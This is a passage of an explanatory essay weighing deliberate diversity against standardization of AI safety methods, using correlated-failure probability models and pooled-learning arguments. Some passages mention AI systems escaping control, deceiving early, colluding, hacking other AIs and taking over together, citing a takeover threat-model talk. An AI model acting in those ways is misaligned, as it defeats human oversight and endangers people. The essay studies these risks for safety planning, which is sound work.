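# The costs of deliberate diversity in AI safety methods

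## What it means to keep safety methods different, and what it may cost

Companies that build advanced AI systems use several methods to keep them from causing harm. A common one is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training shifts the model toward the kind of answer they rated well. Other methods have a second AI system rate the answers according to written principles, or alter the model's internal activity directly. Any of these methods can fail, and nobody yet knows all the conditions under which they do. The industry therefore faces a choice between having every company rely on the same method and deliberately keeping the companies' methods different, so that one hidden flaw can't make them all fail.

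Suppose that five developers are each about to release a powerful system. Researchers have tested one safety method for years and have rarely seen it fail, though they cannot rule out an undiscovered flaw. Four alternatives look promising but have had much less testing. If all five developers use the first method, each gets the best protection available, but a hidden flaw in it would leave all of them exposed. If each uses a different method, a flaw specific to one method cannot affect all five, but four of them give up the method with the best record.

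### Basic terms

Methodological diversity means that different AI developers rely on different methods to make their systems safe. It is deliberate when a regulator, an industry body or the developers themselves maintain it on purpose. Standardization is the opposite process, in which developers adopt the same safety method, test or procedure through agreement, imitation or law. Best practice is the method that the available evidence favors at a given time, so the first method in the example is best practice even if it contains the hidden flaw.

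The remaining terms describe how failures relate to each other, and a model from software engineering helps explain them. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, start from the set of all situations a program may face. The program handles most of them correctly, and those it cannot handle form its failure set. How often it fails in use depends on how often situations from that set arise. The failures of two programs, or two safety methods, are independent if the failure of one does not change the chance that the other fails. They are correlated if they occur together more often than they would if they were independent, which happens when the situations that defeat one method tend also to defeat the other.

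A common-mode failure is the extreme form of this, in which several systems fail from one shared cause. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky explain in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* that duplicate equipment protects a plant when one unit physically breaks down, but a design fault repeated in every unit can disable them all. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) prefers the term common-cause failure. Its guidance for reviewing digital control systems in power plants, *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), lists three conditions that can lead to such a failure: identical requirements or designs, identical copies of software, and unidentified dependencies between systems. The third matters a good deal for AI because two developers may use methods with different names that share a flaw, since both rest on the same training data or the same mistaken assumption about how models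 behave.

In one respect, the engineering comparison fits AI developers loosely. The duplicate units in a power plant all face the same emergency at the same moment, but five AI systems at five companies have different users and tasks, so a flaw they share may not appear everywhere at once. They would fail together only if the triggering condition reached all of them within a short time. Some conditions could well do so. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that certain techniques may work up to some level of AI capability and fail beyond it. Developers who compete closely might cross such a level within months of one another.

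### Which differences count

Developers' methods differ today largely for unplanned reasons. When a company keeps its research secret, rivals can't copy its methods. Competition may lead a company to choose whatever method suits its product or costs least. Some companies neglect precautions that others take. In software engineering, *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* similarly distinguishes diversity that arises naturally, when separate teams choose how to work, from forced diversity, when a higher authority requires the teams to work differently.

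Neglect should not be confused with deliberate diversity. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and a gap remains between the state of the art and the state of practice. A developer that skips a well-known test differs from its competitors, but nobody chose that difference for the protection it gives. Critics therefore should not blame deliberate diversity for the harm such omissions cause, and its supporters cannot cite the industry's present unevenness as protection already in place.

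Diversity between developers is also distinct from having several layers of protection inside one developer. Such layering is usually called defense in depth and has wide support. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023) compares stacking many safety methods to bridge building, where engineers rely on wide margins and redundant parts. Dung and Mai calculate that ten layers that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. If the failures were perfectly correlated, the ten layers would be no better than one.

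That argument does not carry over to the five developers without further steps. Inside one company, a mediocre extra layer does little harm if it does not interfere with the others, because the stronger layers are still there. If a company uses a mediocre method *instead of* a better one, there is no stronger layer behind it, and the company's customers gain no protection from the method a competitor uses. Depth and diversity are independent. All five developers could have depth alone by running the same ten layers, or diversity alone if each relied on a single method that no other developer used. Much of the literature cited in favor of diversity is about depth. The NRC guidance deals with layers of defense within a single plant. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn of "monoculture collapse", in which AI agents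 built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs, but they are discussing agents within one organization.

### The case for diversity

One reason to keep safety methods different is that nobody knows all the ways they can fail. Testing reveals the flaws that testers know how to look for, and a method with an excellent record may still fail under new conditions. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes diversity as protection against uncertainty, which engineers use more heavily as the uncertainty or the stakes increase. With advanced AI, both are high. If all five developers share an unknown flaw, there may be no systems left that still work safely and could help contain the damage. Dung and Mai, writing about layered protection, argue that researchers should often prefer the less reliable of two techniques if its failures are less correlated with those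 of existing techniques. They also see value in keeping methods in reserve, which developers could switch to if the present way of training models caused a serious problem. *A Thousand AI Constitutions* applies the same reasoning to the values that developers give their models, proposing that each laboratory build many AIs on many different written constitutions, in part to spread the risk.

A weaker version of the view is that only research needs to be varied. *a quick list of some problems in ai alignment as a field* holds that a world that survives advanced AI would have far more uncorrelated approaches than ours does, but that this variety need not increase risk while the approaches remain theoretical. That qualification matters because most of the objections arise when a developer releases a powerful system and relies on one of the alternative methods.

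### Three costs

The most direct drawback is that some developers would use **weaker methods**. If the evidence ranks the five methods in the example and each developer must use a different one, four of them can't use the best. Their methods may also have been tested less, which makes them more likely to have faults that a few more years of use would have exposed. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for whatever a developer gives up to make its system safe, often some of the system's performance, and they note that a higher tax gives developers more reason to avoid it. A company that had to use a clumsy method while its competitor used a convenient one would be tempted to apply it halfheartedly. The size of this drawback depends on how much worse the alternatives are, and it would disappear if all five methods were known to be equally good.

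Deliberate diversity would also **split effort**. Each method needs its own engineers, software tools and tests, and outside experts who understand it well enough to criticize it. Five developers who use the same method can share most of these resources and benefit from each other's improvements. Some alternatives require even more work. Dung and Mai discuss Scientist AI, a proposal to build systems that explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of their own. It requires new architectures and training procedures, so a developer could not simply add it to an existing model. However, five teams working on one method make less than five times the progress of one team, because at some point they repeat each other's work. The fifth team might achieve more on a neglected alternative.

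The third cost is **slower learning** from use. Engineers estimate a program's reliability largely by treating its past behavior as a sample of its future behavior, and as Littlewood and colleagues stress, this works only when the two are alike. Experience with one safety method is therefore weak evidence about another. Suppose that a flaw appears in one of every 2,000 situations and that each of five developers observes its system in 1,000 of them. A developer alone with its method has about a 39 percent chance of seeing the flaw. Five developers who share the method and report what they see to one another have about a 92 percent chance. Diversity also makes accidents harder to investigate. If one of five developers using the same method has an accident, investigators can look for what that company did differently, but if the method, the model and the training data all differ, they have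 trouble telling which was to blame. Developers who share a method are likely to find its flaw sooner, but all five systems have the flaw until then, and the advantage disappears if the developers keep their failures secret.

### The view that similarity is lucky

A short comment on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI safety, goes further and calls it lucky that laboratories build AI in much the same way. They use the same general approach (deep learning), nearly the same architecture (the transformer), the same data (the text of the internet) and the same training objective, and they sell the same product, a chatbot for the public.

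The writer sees two advantages in similarity. First, it ties the chances of catastrophe together. If four laboratories build four different designs, humanity faces extinction if any one of them is dangerous enough, which is more likely than a single shared design being dangerous enough. Second, safety researchers need to understand one design instead of a dozen. Researchers who study what happens inside a model, for example, would have a much harder task if some laboratories used transformers and others used entirely different kinds of network.

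The second point is the drawback of split effort again, seen from outside the companies. The first is new because it applies even if none of the alternatives is worse. Four designs with separate, equal chances of causing disaster would carry more total risk than one. The writer concludes that secret research is harmful to the extent that it leads laboratories to different designs, and that a laboratory with unusual ideas may add more risk than competitors who are further ahead.

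But the comment's argument assumes, without defending it, that one developer's failure is enough for catastrophe. If catastrophe requires every developer to fail, the same reasoning favors different designs, because a shared flaw could make them all fail. The comment is also about how laboratories build AI systems in general, not just their safety methods. Two laboratories could train nearly identical models and still protect them in different ways.

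### Standards for methods, tests and reports

Industries usually make their practices alike through technical standards. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung set out the general case for such standards in AI safety when the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal. In the United States, standards often begin with informal networks of industry experts who converge on practices that seem to work. Private standards bodies then turn some of these practices into precise formal standards, legislators may refer to the standards in law, and international bodies try to align standards across countries. A new company can follow a standard without repeating the trial and error behind it, and specialists who learned the standard at one company can use their skills at the next.

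O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the process can be slow, that industry can capture it, and that it inherently favors uniformity over experiment in regulation. In reply, a reader who had written an earlier report on AI standards added that standards rarely influence the leading companies and mostly spread those companies' good practices to everyone else, which raises the minimum. If this is right, the case for standards is strongest for a newcomer that would otherwise do little, and weaker for a leading developer that has to choose between two serious methods.

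An industry can also standardize some things and leave others open. The US government's definition of a standard, which O'Keefe and colleagues quote, covers terms, procedures and test methods. Developers can train their models in different ways and still put them through the same test, such as whether a model will help a user make a weapon. Even developers that share neither methods nor tests can report accidents on the same form, stating what the system did, which safeguards were active and how someone noticed the problem. A shared test makes different methods easier to compare, and a shared form helps developers understand each other's accidents, so each could limit how much diversity slows learning without requiring anyone to give up a method.

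Shared tests bring back part of the original problem. If every developer uses the same test and it overlooks some danger, every developer will release a system with that danger, however different their methods are. The Gradient Institute (2026), an Australian research organization, therefore recommends that evaluations include genuinely different methods. A shared form for reports is less risky because no system depends on it for protection, but if the form omits a certain kind of failure, the whole industry will be more likely to miss it.

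## Probability models of shared and separate failures

Three developers may be safer sharing one method or using three different ones, depending on how many developers must fail to cause a catastrophe. The LessWrong comment that called similarity lucky covers only the case where one failure is enough.

### One failure, every failure, or the sum

Suppose that each developer's method has some chance of failing badly over the next few years, and write p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the chances at three developers. In the any-failure case, one developer's failure is enough for catastrophe, so the world escapes only if all three methods hold. If the failures are independent,

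risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃).

In the all-fail case, catastrophe follows only if every developer fails, perhaps because a system that still works can help contain the ones that don't. For independent failures,

risk = p₁ × p₂ × p₃.

In the additive case, each failure does its own damage and the total harm is the sum. If the three failures would do harm of h₁, h₂ and h₃,

expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃.

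The additive formula holds whether or not the failures are independent, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the terms are correlated.

If all three developers use one method with a 5 percent chance of containing a fatal flaw, either all three fail or none does. The chance that at least one fails and the chance that all three fail are therefore both 5 percent. If they instead use three methods that fail independently, with chances of 5, 10 and 15 percent, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85, or 27.3 percent. The chance that all three fail is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.15, or 0.075 percent.

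| Arrangement | At least one fails | All three fail | Expected number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared method, 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.15 |
| Three independent methods, 5% each | 14.3% | 0.0125% | 0.15 |
| Three independent methods, 5%, 10% and 15% | 27.3% | 0.075% | 0.30 |

The any-failure risk rises from 5 to 27.3 percent for two reasons, which the middle row separates. Independence alone raises it to 14.3 percent, because there are three separate 5 percent chances of disaster instead of one. The other 13 points come from the alternatives being weaker than the leading method. Better research could remove those 13 points by making the alternatives as good as the leading method, but removing the nine points from independence would require lowering every method's failure rate well below 5 percent.

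In the additive case, expected harm depends only on the failure rates. Three developers using the best method can expect 0.15 failures between them, whether or not they share its flaw, and 0.30 if they use the mixed methods. The best method therefore does less expected harm, and correlation affects only how that harm is distributed. A shared flaw means a 5 percent chance of three failures at once, whereas independent flaws mostly produce one failure at a time. This difference would matter if three simultaneous failures did more than three times the damage of one, for instance because customers had no working competitor to turn to. The situation would then fall between the additive case and the all-fail case.

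In an intermediate case, where any two failures are enough for catastrophe, the risk is still 5 percent with the shared method but 2.6 percent with the three unequal methods. Diversity therefore reduces the risk by a factor of about two, compared with nearly seventy when all three methods must fail.

The all-fail figure of 0.075 percent holds only if the failures are fully independent. Suppose the three methods keep their failure chances of 5, 10 and 15 percent but all rest on one mistaken assumption, which has a 3 percent chance of defeating all of them together. The all-fail risk rises to about 3 percent, forty times higher, while the any-failure risk falls only to 22.8 percent. Diversity then loses most of its protection against all three methods failing, but most of the added risk that at least one will fail remains.

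Such common causes are plausible in AI. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, cite earlier findings that models from different leading laboratories choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. In their own study of 38 language models, they estimated how differently two models generate text by measuring how much a compression program could exploit patterns common to both models' answers. They then compared the models' mistakes on ten unrelated sets of test questions. Pairs that generated text more differently shared fewer mistakes. On a scale where zero means chance, agreement on wrong answers fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different, which is still above chance. The study measured errors in answering questions, so its numbers do not carry over to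 failures of safety methods. However, the finding makes it unsafe to assume that two systems fail independently merely because they come from different companies.

### Why separately built systems fail together

The three-developer example assumes that a shared method either works for every developer who uses it or fails for all of them. In practice, companies apply the same method with different staff, data and models, so one may succeed where another fails. Software engineers faced the same problem when they asked separate teams to write programs to one specification. Many expected programs from teams that never spoke to each other to fail independently.

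In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee showed why this does not follow. Their model gives every possible input a difficulty, which is the chance that a team using a given method will produce a program that fails on that input. If two teams work in complete isolation, both programs fail on a particular input with a chance equal to its difficulty squared. Averaging this over all the inputs that the programs will meet gives

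chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

The squared average is the rate of joint failure expected if failures were independent. The variance measures how unevenly difficulty is spread over the inputs, and it is positive unless every input is equally difficult. Programs written by two isolated teams using the same method will therefore fail together more often than independence predicts. When one program fails, the input was probably hard, so the other program is more likely to have failed too.

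The effect can be large. In an invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, with five possible inputs and four possible programs, one randomly chosen program fails on 0.58 percent of inputs. Two programs would fail together on about 0.003 percent if their failures were independent, but they actually fail together on 0.37 percent. Adding the second program therefore prevents only about a third of the first program's failures.

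### Choosing methods that find different things hard

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to forced diversity, in which somebody requires the teams to use different methods. Each method now has its own difficulty for each input, and

chance that A and B both fail = (A's average) × (B's average) + covariance.

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, zero if the two difficulties are unrelated, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. With a negative covariance, two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project.

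In one example, 90 percent of inputs are easy and 10 percent are hard. Method A fails on 1 percent of the easy inputs and 41 percent of the hard ones, which averages 5 percent. Method B fails on 10 percent of each kind, twice A's overall rate.

Two separate uses of A fail together on 1.69 percent of inputs (0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41²). In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, 0.25 percentage points of this come from the square of A's average failure rate and 1.44 from the variance of that rate across inputs. A and B fail together on only 0.5 percent of inputs (0.05 × 0.10), because B's failure rate is the same on every input and the covariance is therefore zero. If catastrophe requires both to fail, replacing one use of A with B cuts the risk by more than two thirds, even though B is less reliable.

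The ranking reverses in the any-failure case. The chance that at least one of two systems fails is the sum of their separate chances of failing minus the chance that both fail. This is 5 + 5 − 1.69, or 8.3 percent, for two uses of A, and 5 + 10 − 0.5, or 14.5 percent, for A with B. If each method's failure rate stays fixed, lowering the chance that both fail raises the chance that at least one fails by the same amount, so no change in correlation can help in both cases.

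Diversity can also help less than expected in the all-fail case. Suppose method C fails on 5 percent of easy inputs and 55 percent of hard ones. Its average failure rate is 10 percent, the same as B's, but like A, it is weak on hard inputs.

| Pair of systems | Both fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| A and a separate use of A | 1.69% | 8.3% |
| A and B | 0.5% | 14.5% |
| A and C | 2.3% | 12.7% |
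| B and a separate use of B | 1.0% | 19.0% |

Pairing A with C is worse on both counts than using A twice. In the last row, two uses of B fail together less often than two uses of A, even though B is half as reliable, because there is no class of inputs on which B regularly fails. Littlewood and colleagues conclude more generally that a manager can go wrong either by adding a method that is different but too unreliable, or by insisting on the individually best methods when two inferior ones would fail together less often.

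### The break-even condition

Every pair under consideration includes one use of A, which fails 5 percent of the time. By the definition of conditional probability, the chance that both systems fail is that 5 percent multiplied by the chance that the partner fails when A has failed. In the all-fail case, replacing a second A with another method, even a worse one, therefore helps if and only if the replacement is less likely than a second A to fail when the first A fails.

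In the example, 82 percent of A's failures occur on hard inputs. When A fails, a second A fails 33.8 percent of the time, B fails 10 percent of the time and C fails 46 percent of the time. B is therefore a much better partner for A than a second A would be. A method with a constant failure rate could fail on up to 33.8 percent of all inputs, nearly seven times A's average, and still be a better partner than a second A. C is a worse partner than a second A, even though its average failure rate is far below 33.8 percent.

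Whether a replacement meets this condition depends heavily on what sharing a method means in practice. If two developers run exact copies of one system, the second always fails when the first does, and almost any replacement meets the condition. If they applied the method separately and their systems already differ in many details, they have some of the protection without forced diversity, and the condition is harder to meet. Two AI companies that both train their models on human ratings fall between these cases, since their raters and models differ but both are exposed to the weaknesses of human judgment.

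In the any-failure case, where one failure is enough to cause a disaster, a partner adds risk only on inputs that A handles correctly. The first use of A succeeds and a second use fails on 3.3 percent of all inputs. If B replaces the second use, this rises to 9.5 percent. An exact copy of A never fails where A succeeds, so no partner can be safer than that.

In these models, both programs receive the same input at the same time. For AI developers, an input must therefore represent a condition that reaches several companies in the same period, such as a new technique for manipulating AI models. If each company met hard inputs at unrelated times, two users of A would both fail in the same period at a rate of 5 percent × 5 percent, or 0.25 percent, compared with 0.5 percent for one user of A and one of B. Using the more reliable method at both companies would then be better even if the only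 concern were that all of them fail together. Forced diversity is justified only to the extent that hard conditions reach companies together, or that developers are uncertain about a flaw they would all share.

Littlewood and Miller also studied how to divide several methods among a larger group of systems. They proved that with five systems, of which only one has to work, and three equally good methods, it is better to use two of the methods twice and one once than to use a single method three times. The proof covers only groups in which one working system is enough, and Littlewood and colleagues warn that the result may not hold when a majority has to work. Suppose that separately built programs fail independently, and that each has an 80 percent chance of failing on a particular input. Three exact copies of one program would fail on it 80 percent of the time, but at least two of three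 separate programs would fail on it 89.6 percent of the time. Independence makes a majority more dependable only on inputs that each program usually gets right.

To estimate the variance for one method, an engineer would need many programs built with it and a record of which inputs make each one fail. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that managers usually lack the figures needed to weigh a method's weakness against its difference from the others. Without these figures, managers can apply the break-even condition only by judging whether there is a specific reason to expect the second method to work where the first has failed.

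### Isolating teams and sharing tests

The models described so far assume that nothing links the teams while they work. In practice, the teams answer to the same client, read the same textbooks and often run the same tests. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, add these shared influences to the models and prove when removing them helps. They consider a pair of systems where only one has to work.

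If two teams follow the same process, replacing a shared influence with two independent ones of the same kind never increases the expected chance that both teams fail. For example, each team could draw its own set of test cases by the same procedure instead of sharing one set. The proof applies Eckhardt and Lee's argument that a shared influence adds a variance term, which separation removes.

When the teams follow different processes, the variance becomes a covariance, which can be positive or negative. Separating the teams still helps if a shared influence pushes both the same way. For example, a client who moves the delivery date forward makes both programs worse, so teams with unrelated deadlines would fail together less often. Separation hurts if the influence pushes the teams in opposite directions. A manager who watches both projects and forbids the second team to use the first team's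 algorithm links them in a way that may reduce joint failures. Deliberate diversity can therefore require more coordination between developers.

Salako and Strigini add the condition that separation must leave each team's own reliability unchanged. Canceling a shared round of testing would remove a common influence, but both programs would keep faults that the tests would have caught. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 aircraft because isolating the teams would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps protect against errors in the requirements. Salako and Strigini treat this as a trade-off, with options between total isolation and no diversity. A little communication might improve each program by more than it increases the overlap in their failures.

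This kind of separation makes the programs less likely to fail together but leaves each one's reliability unchanged, so it must increase the chance that at least one fails. Salako and Strigini's theorem is therefore an argument for sharing influences when AI developers face the any-failure case.

In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Littlewood assume that tests detect every fault they trigger and that programmers then fix every fault found. Two programs tested separately still fail independently on any given input. Using the same tests for both removes this independence, because a fault that the tests miss in one program is more likely to survive in the other. When teams use the same method, a common set of tests always leaves at least as many joint failures as separate sets of the same size. When teams use different methods, a common set can leave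 more or fewer joint failures, and Popov and Littlewood could not say which conditions lead to each result.

What developers should do also depends on the cost of tests. Popov and Littlewood point out that if tests are expensive to write but cheap to run, each program can undergo both sets. Suppose that two programs contain the same fault and that each set of tests has an even chance of exposing it. With one common set, both programs keep the fault half the time. With a separate set for each program, both keep it a quarter of the time, but at least one keeps it three quarters of the time. If both programs undergo both sets, the fault survives only when both sets miss it, so both programs keep it a quarter of the time and neither keeps it otherwise. Pooling the tests is therefore as good as separation in the all-fail case and far better in the any-failure case.

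If running the tests is the main expense, each program can undergo only one set, and using a different set for each program is better for preventing joint failure. Among AI evaluations, a fixed list of questions costs little to run on another company's model, whereas a month of attacks by human experts costs roughly the same each time.

Popov and Littlewood also examine testing in which engineers look for disagreements between two programs' outputs, which does not require knowing the right answer. In the worst case, the programs always give the same wrong answer when they fail together, so the comparison finds only faults that one of them has alone. Fixing these faults improves each program but does not change the chance that both fail. The same could happen to two AI developers who checked their systems only against each other.

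### When a less reliable technique deserves priority

Dung and Mai prefer less correlated techniques because of the benefit of stacking several layers of protection. In their example, ten independent layers are far safer than a single technique ten times as reliable, but they state that this holds only if a safety failure requires all ten to fail at once (the all-fail case). That assumption is reasonable for protections stacked inside one system, which is the setting they have in mind.

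Their paper then examines how far seven techniques share seven general weaknesses: a high cost of using the technique, extreme or sudden growth in AI capability, early deception by the AI, collusion between AI systems, narrow training that causes broad misbehavior, tasks that are as hard to check as to do, and dangerous generalization from safety training to new situations. The cheap techniques that now dominate have nearly the same weaknesses as one another. Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one share five.

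Two other techniques, debate and representation engineering, complement each other. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters a model's internal activity that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai judge that debate has five of the weaknesses and representation engineering has two, and that they share only dangerous generalization. They see this as a reason to develop the two techniques together.

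The same table has a very different meaning if one developer relies on debate and another on representation engineering, and the advice then depends heavily on the setting. In the all-fail case, only the one weakness the techniques share can defeat both. In the any-failure case, a weakness in either technique is enough, and the two have six between them, compared with two if both developers used representation engineering. These counts are not probabilities, and Dung and Mai describe their assessment as exploratory and uncertain. In the additive case, the lack of overlap has no value of its own, and the developers should choose whichever technique fails less often.

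Developers can also benefit from uncorrelated techniques without each using a different one. Suppose a developer can combine the methods with failure chances of 5, 10 and 15 percent. If their failures are independent, the combined stack has a 0.075 percent chance of failing. If all three developers adopted that same stack, the risk would be 0.075 percent even in the any-failure case, compared with 27.3 percent if each used a different method.

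Some methods cannot feasibly be combined. Dung and Mai expect techniques that build on the usual way of training language models to combine easily, but they knew of no demonstration of debate in a leading general-purpose system. Some proposals would also replace the usual training. The case for having different developers use different methods is therefore strongest for methods that no single developer can combine.

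### Which case describes advanced AI

The any-failure case fits the belief that a single very capable system could do irreversible damage. If such a system escaped its developer's control and gained resources faster than others could respond, competitors' better methods would not help. They also would not help if a model could assist someone in making a weapon capable of killing millions, because the attacker would use the model with the weakest safeguards. The problem is clearest when one developer is well ahead of the rest, because no other system would be strong enough to contain the leader's.

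Another account of catastrophe points toward the all-fail case. *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes the route to disaster that its speaker considers most likely. AI systems become able to disempower humanity and do so together, through "simultaneous failures across many systems rather than a single system behaving badly". On this view, a society that relies on many AI systems could survive one of them misbehaving if enough of the others remained loyal and could help detect and stop it. Using different safety methods across the systems would make that more likely.

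A failure of many systems may still involve only one developer, since one company may run a great many copies of its model with the same safety method, and those copies could make up most of the AI in use. The all-fail case requires that other developers' systems be sound and strong enough to matter, and that failure not spread between systems. If a misaligned system could persuade or hack the others, their different training would protect them less than the formula for independent failures implies.

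Many failures fall short of catastrophe but do harm that a competitor's success cannot prevent. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice harms its own users whatever other developers do, so the additive formula applies. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* argues that people can still learn from failures short of an existential catastrophe, for example by catching AI systems in an attempt to take over. Its example of a try that allows no such learning is a small experiment near a supervolcano, which is very unlikely to cause an eruption that kills everyone, but would leave nobody to correct the mistake if it did. The same industry may face additive harm in most years and the any-failure case in rare ones. Both cases favor having every developer use the best available method, so the argument for diversity across developers depends on how much of the danger lies in or near the all-fail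 case.

The three-developer example allows a rough estimate of when the shared method is safer. Let *s* be the chance that one failure is enough to cause catastrophe, and assume that otherwise all three developers must fail. The mixed methods then carry a risk of *s* × 27.3 percent plus (1 − *s*) × 0.075 percent, which equals the shared method's 5 percent when *s* is about 18 percent. Above that threshold, the shared method is safer. The threshold would rise to 35 percent if all three methods were as good as the best, and fall to 10 percent if the mixed methods had the 3 percent common cause described earlier.

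These thresholds come from invented numbers, but the direction of the result is general. Risks add when any one failure is enough to cause harm, and they multiply when harm requires every method to fail. So even a modest chance that one failure is enough can outweigh the protection that diversity gives in all other cases.

### When nobody knows which method is best

Suppose the developers no longer know which method fails 5 percent of the time and which fails 15, only that the three methods differ. An industry that chooses one of them at random as its standard faces an average risk of 10 percent. The figures for the mix stay the same, at 27.3 percent in the any-failure case and 0.075 percent in the all-fail case.

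Diversity therefore has a smaller disadvantage when developers don't know which method is best. In the additive case the disadvantage disappears, since three developers can expect 0.30 failures whether they use all three methods or one picked blindly, and the mix ensures that they don't all adopt the worst one. In the all-fail case the mix's advantage grows further. In the any-failure case a single standard is still better, even when chosen blindly, because the chance that at least one of several methods fails is at least as high as the failure chance of the worst one. The break-even value of *s* rises from 18 to 36 percent.

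A similar result holds for methods that developers apply separately. On any input, A's difficulty multiplied by B's is no greater than the average of the squares of the two difficulties. So using A and B together produces, on average, no more joint failures than choosing one of them by coin toss and using it twice. In the earlier example, the joint failure rate is 0.5 percent for the pair and 1.35 percent for the coin toss. Salako and Strigini prove a related rule that allows for common influences. If two uses of A would be as safe as two uses of B, using one of each is at least as safe as using either method twice.

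Developers are seldom wholly ignorant, and they may be good at picking the better method when left alone. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, calculate how good they would have to be. They consider two programs of which only one has to work, and they assume the worst about overlap, namely that the pair is faulty whenever both programs are. If method A is less likely than B to yield a faulty program, and *k* is A's chance of doing so divided by B's, then leaving developers free to choose is better only if they pick A with a probability above

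1 / (1 + √*k*).

If A is ten times better, *k* is 0.1 and developers must choose it more than 76 percent of the time. If A is a hundred times better, the threshold is 91 percent. A larger difference strengthens the case for requiring both methods because the worst outcome is for both programs to come from B, and the worse B is, the more important it is to rule that out.

Diversity can protect against unusually bad results, and average failure rates can understate this protection. Littlewood and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which adding a second, diverse program only halves the average failure rate, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Yet the failure rate that engineers can promise with 99 percent confidence improves tenfold, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, because a bad program is seldom paired with an equally bad one that has the same faults. For a regulator who must approve one particular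 system, the rate that engineers can promise may matter more than the average.

The hedge loses its main justification once there is strong evidence that one method, A, is better than the other, B. Under the same worst-case assumption, two programs made with A are then safer than one of each, by a factor equal to the difference between the methods. The remaining reason to use B is the hope that its faults will lie in different places from A's, but Popov and colleagues say they have no theory to predict how often they will. Diversity provides no hedge in the any-failure case, because assigning some developer to every method guarantees that somebody uses the worst one.

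## Models and group experiments on how fast a field learns

### Pooled experience

A safety method that has never failed in 3,000 uses may still have a failure rate above zero. If the rate is *p* and the uses are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.1 percent, so a statistician can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 0.1 percent. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing three by the number of failure-free uses. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

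If five developers spread the same 3,000 uses evenly over five methods, each method has only 600 failure-free uses. The limit for each is then 3/600, or 0.5 percent. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent for all five methods would take 15,000 failure-free uses in total.

Developers who split their uses among five methods can claim the same limit on their average failure rate as if they had shared one method, as long as they keep using the five in equal shares. If the five failure rates add up to about 0.5 percent, an average of 0.1 percent each, the chance that all the methods get through 600 uses each without a failure is 5 percent. The developers know less about each particular method, because one of the five could account for the whole 0.5 percent and the record would not show which. This matters when a company wants to borrow a competitor's method, or when a regulator has to approve one.

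The rule of three assumes that somebody would have noticed any failure, and that past uses are comparable with one another and with future uses. But five companies that all train on human ratings have different models and customers. If the method works better at some companies than at others, the pooled record again limits only the average failure rate, and the rate at one company could be as high as 0.5 percent. That company would know no more about its own safety than if no other company used its method.

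Developers who share a method tend to find a rare flaw in it sooner, and they need only one repair. Suppose that each developer handles 600 uses a month and that a flaw causes one failure in every 3,000 uses on average. Five developers who share the method will see the first failure after about a month. If they use five different methods, each with its own such flaw, the last of the five flaws will take more than eleven months to appear, on average. The industry will also go through five first failures instead of one, and engineers will have to devise five repairs. Some methods may have no such flaw, but if every method is equally likely to have one, five methods will still produce, on average, five times as many first failures as one.

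One repair is enough only if it also works on other developers' models and the industry can recover from the first failure.

### Settling too early

Pooling experience helps developers learn about the method they have chosen, but after 3,000 uses of that method they have still learned nothing about the four that nobody used. In 1991 James March, who studied how organizations learn, described this as a conflict between exploitation (using and refining what already works) and exploration (trying alternatives that may turn out worse).

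March simulated an organization with a shared code of beliefs about the world, some of them false. Members gradually adopt the beliefs in the code, and the organization gradually revises the code to match members whose beliefs are more accurate than the code's. If members adopt the code quickly, they soon all agree, and the code stops improving. If they adopt it slowly, unusual beliefs survive long enough for the correct ones to enter the code, and the organization ends up with more accurate beliefs. Best practice plays a similar role among AI developers. Adopting it quickly protects each developer now but removes the variety that could reveal a better method.

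The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed in 2007 that a group can go wrong in this way even if every member reasons correctly. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* begins with four medical researchers who must choose between a well-understood treatment and a new one that is better. The researchers put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent. Each uses the treatment that seems better to them, so only the last two try the new one.

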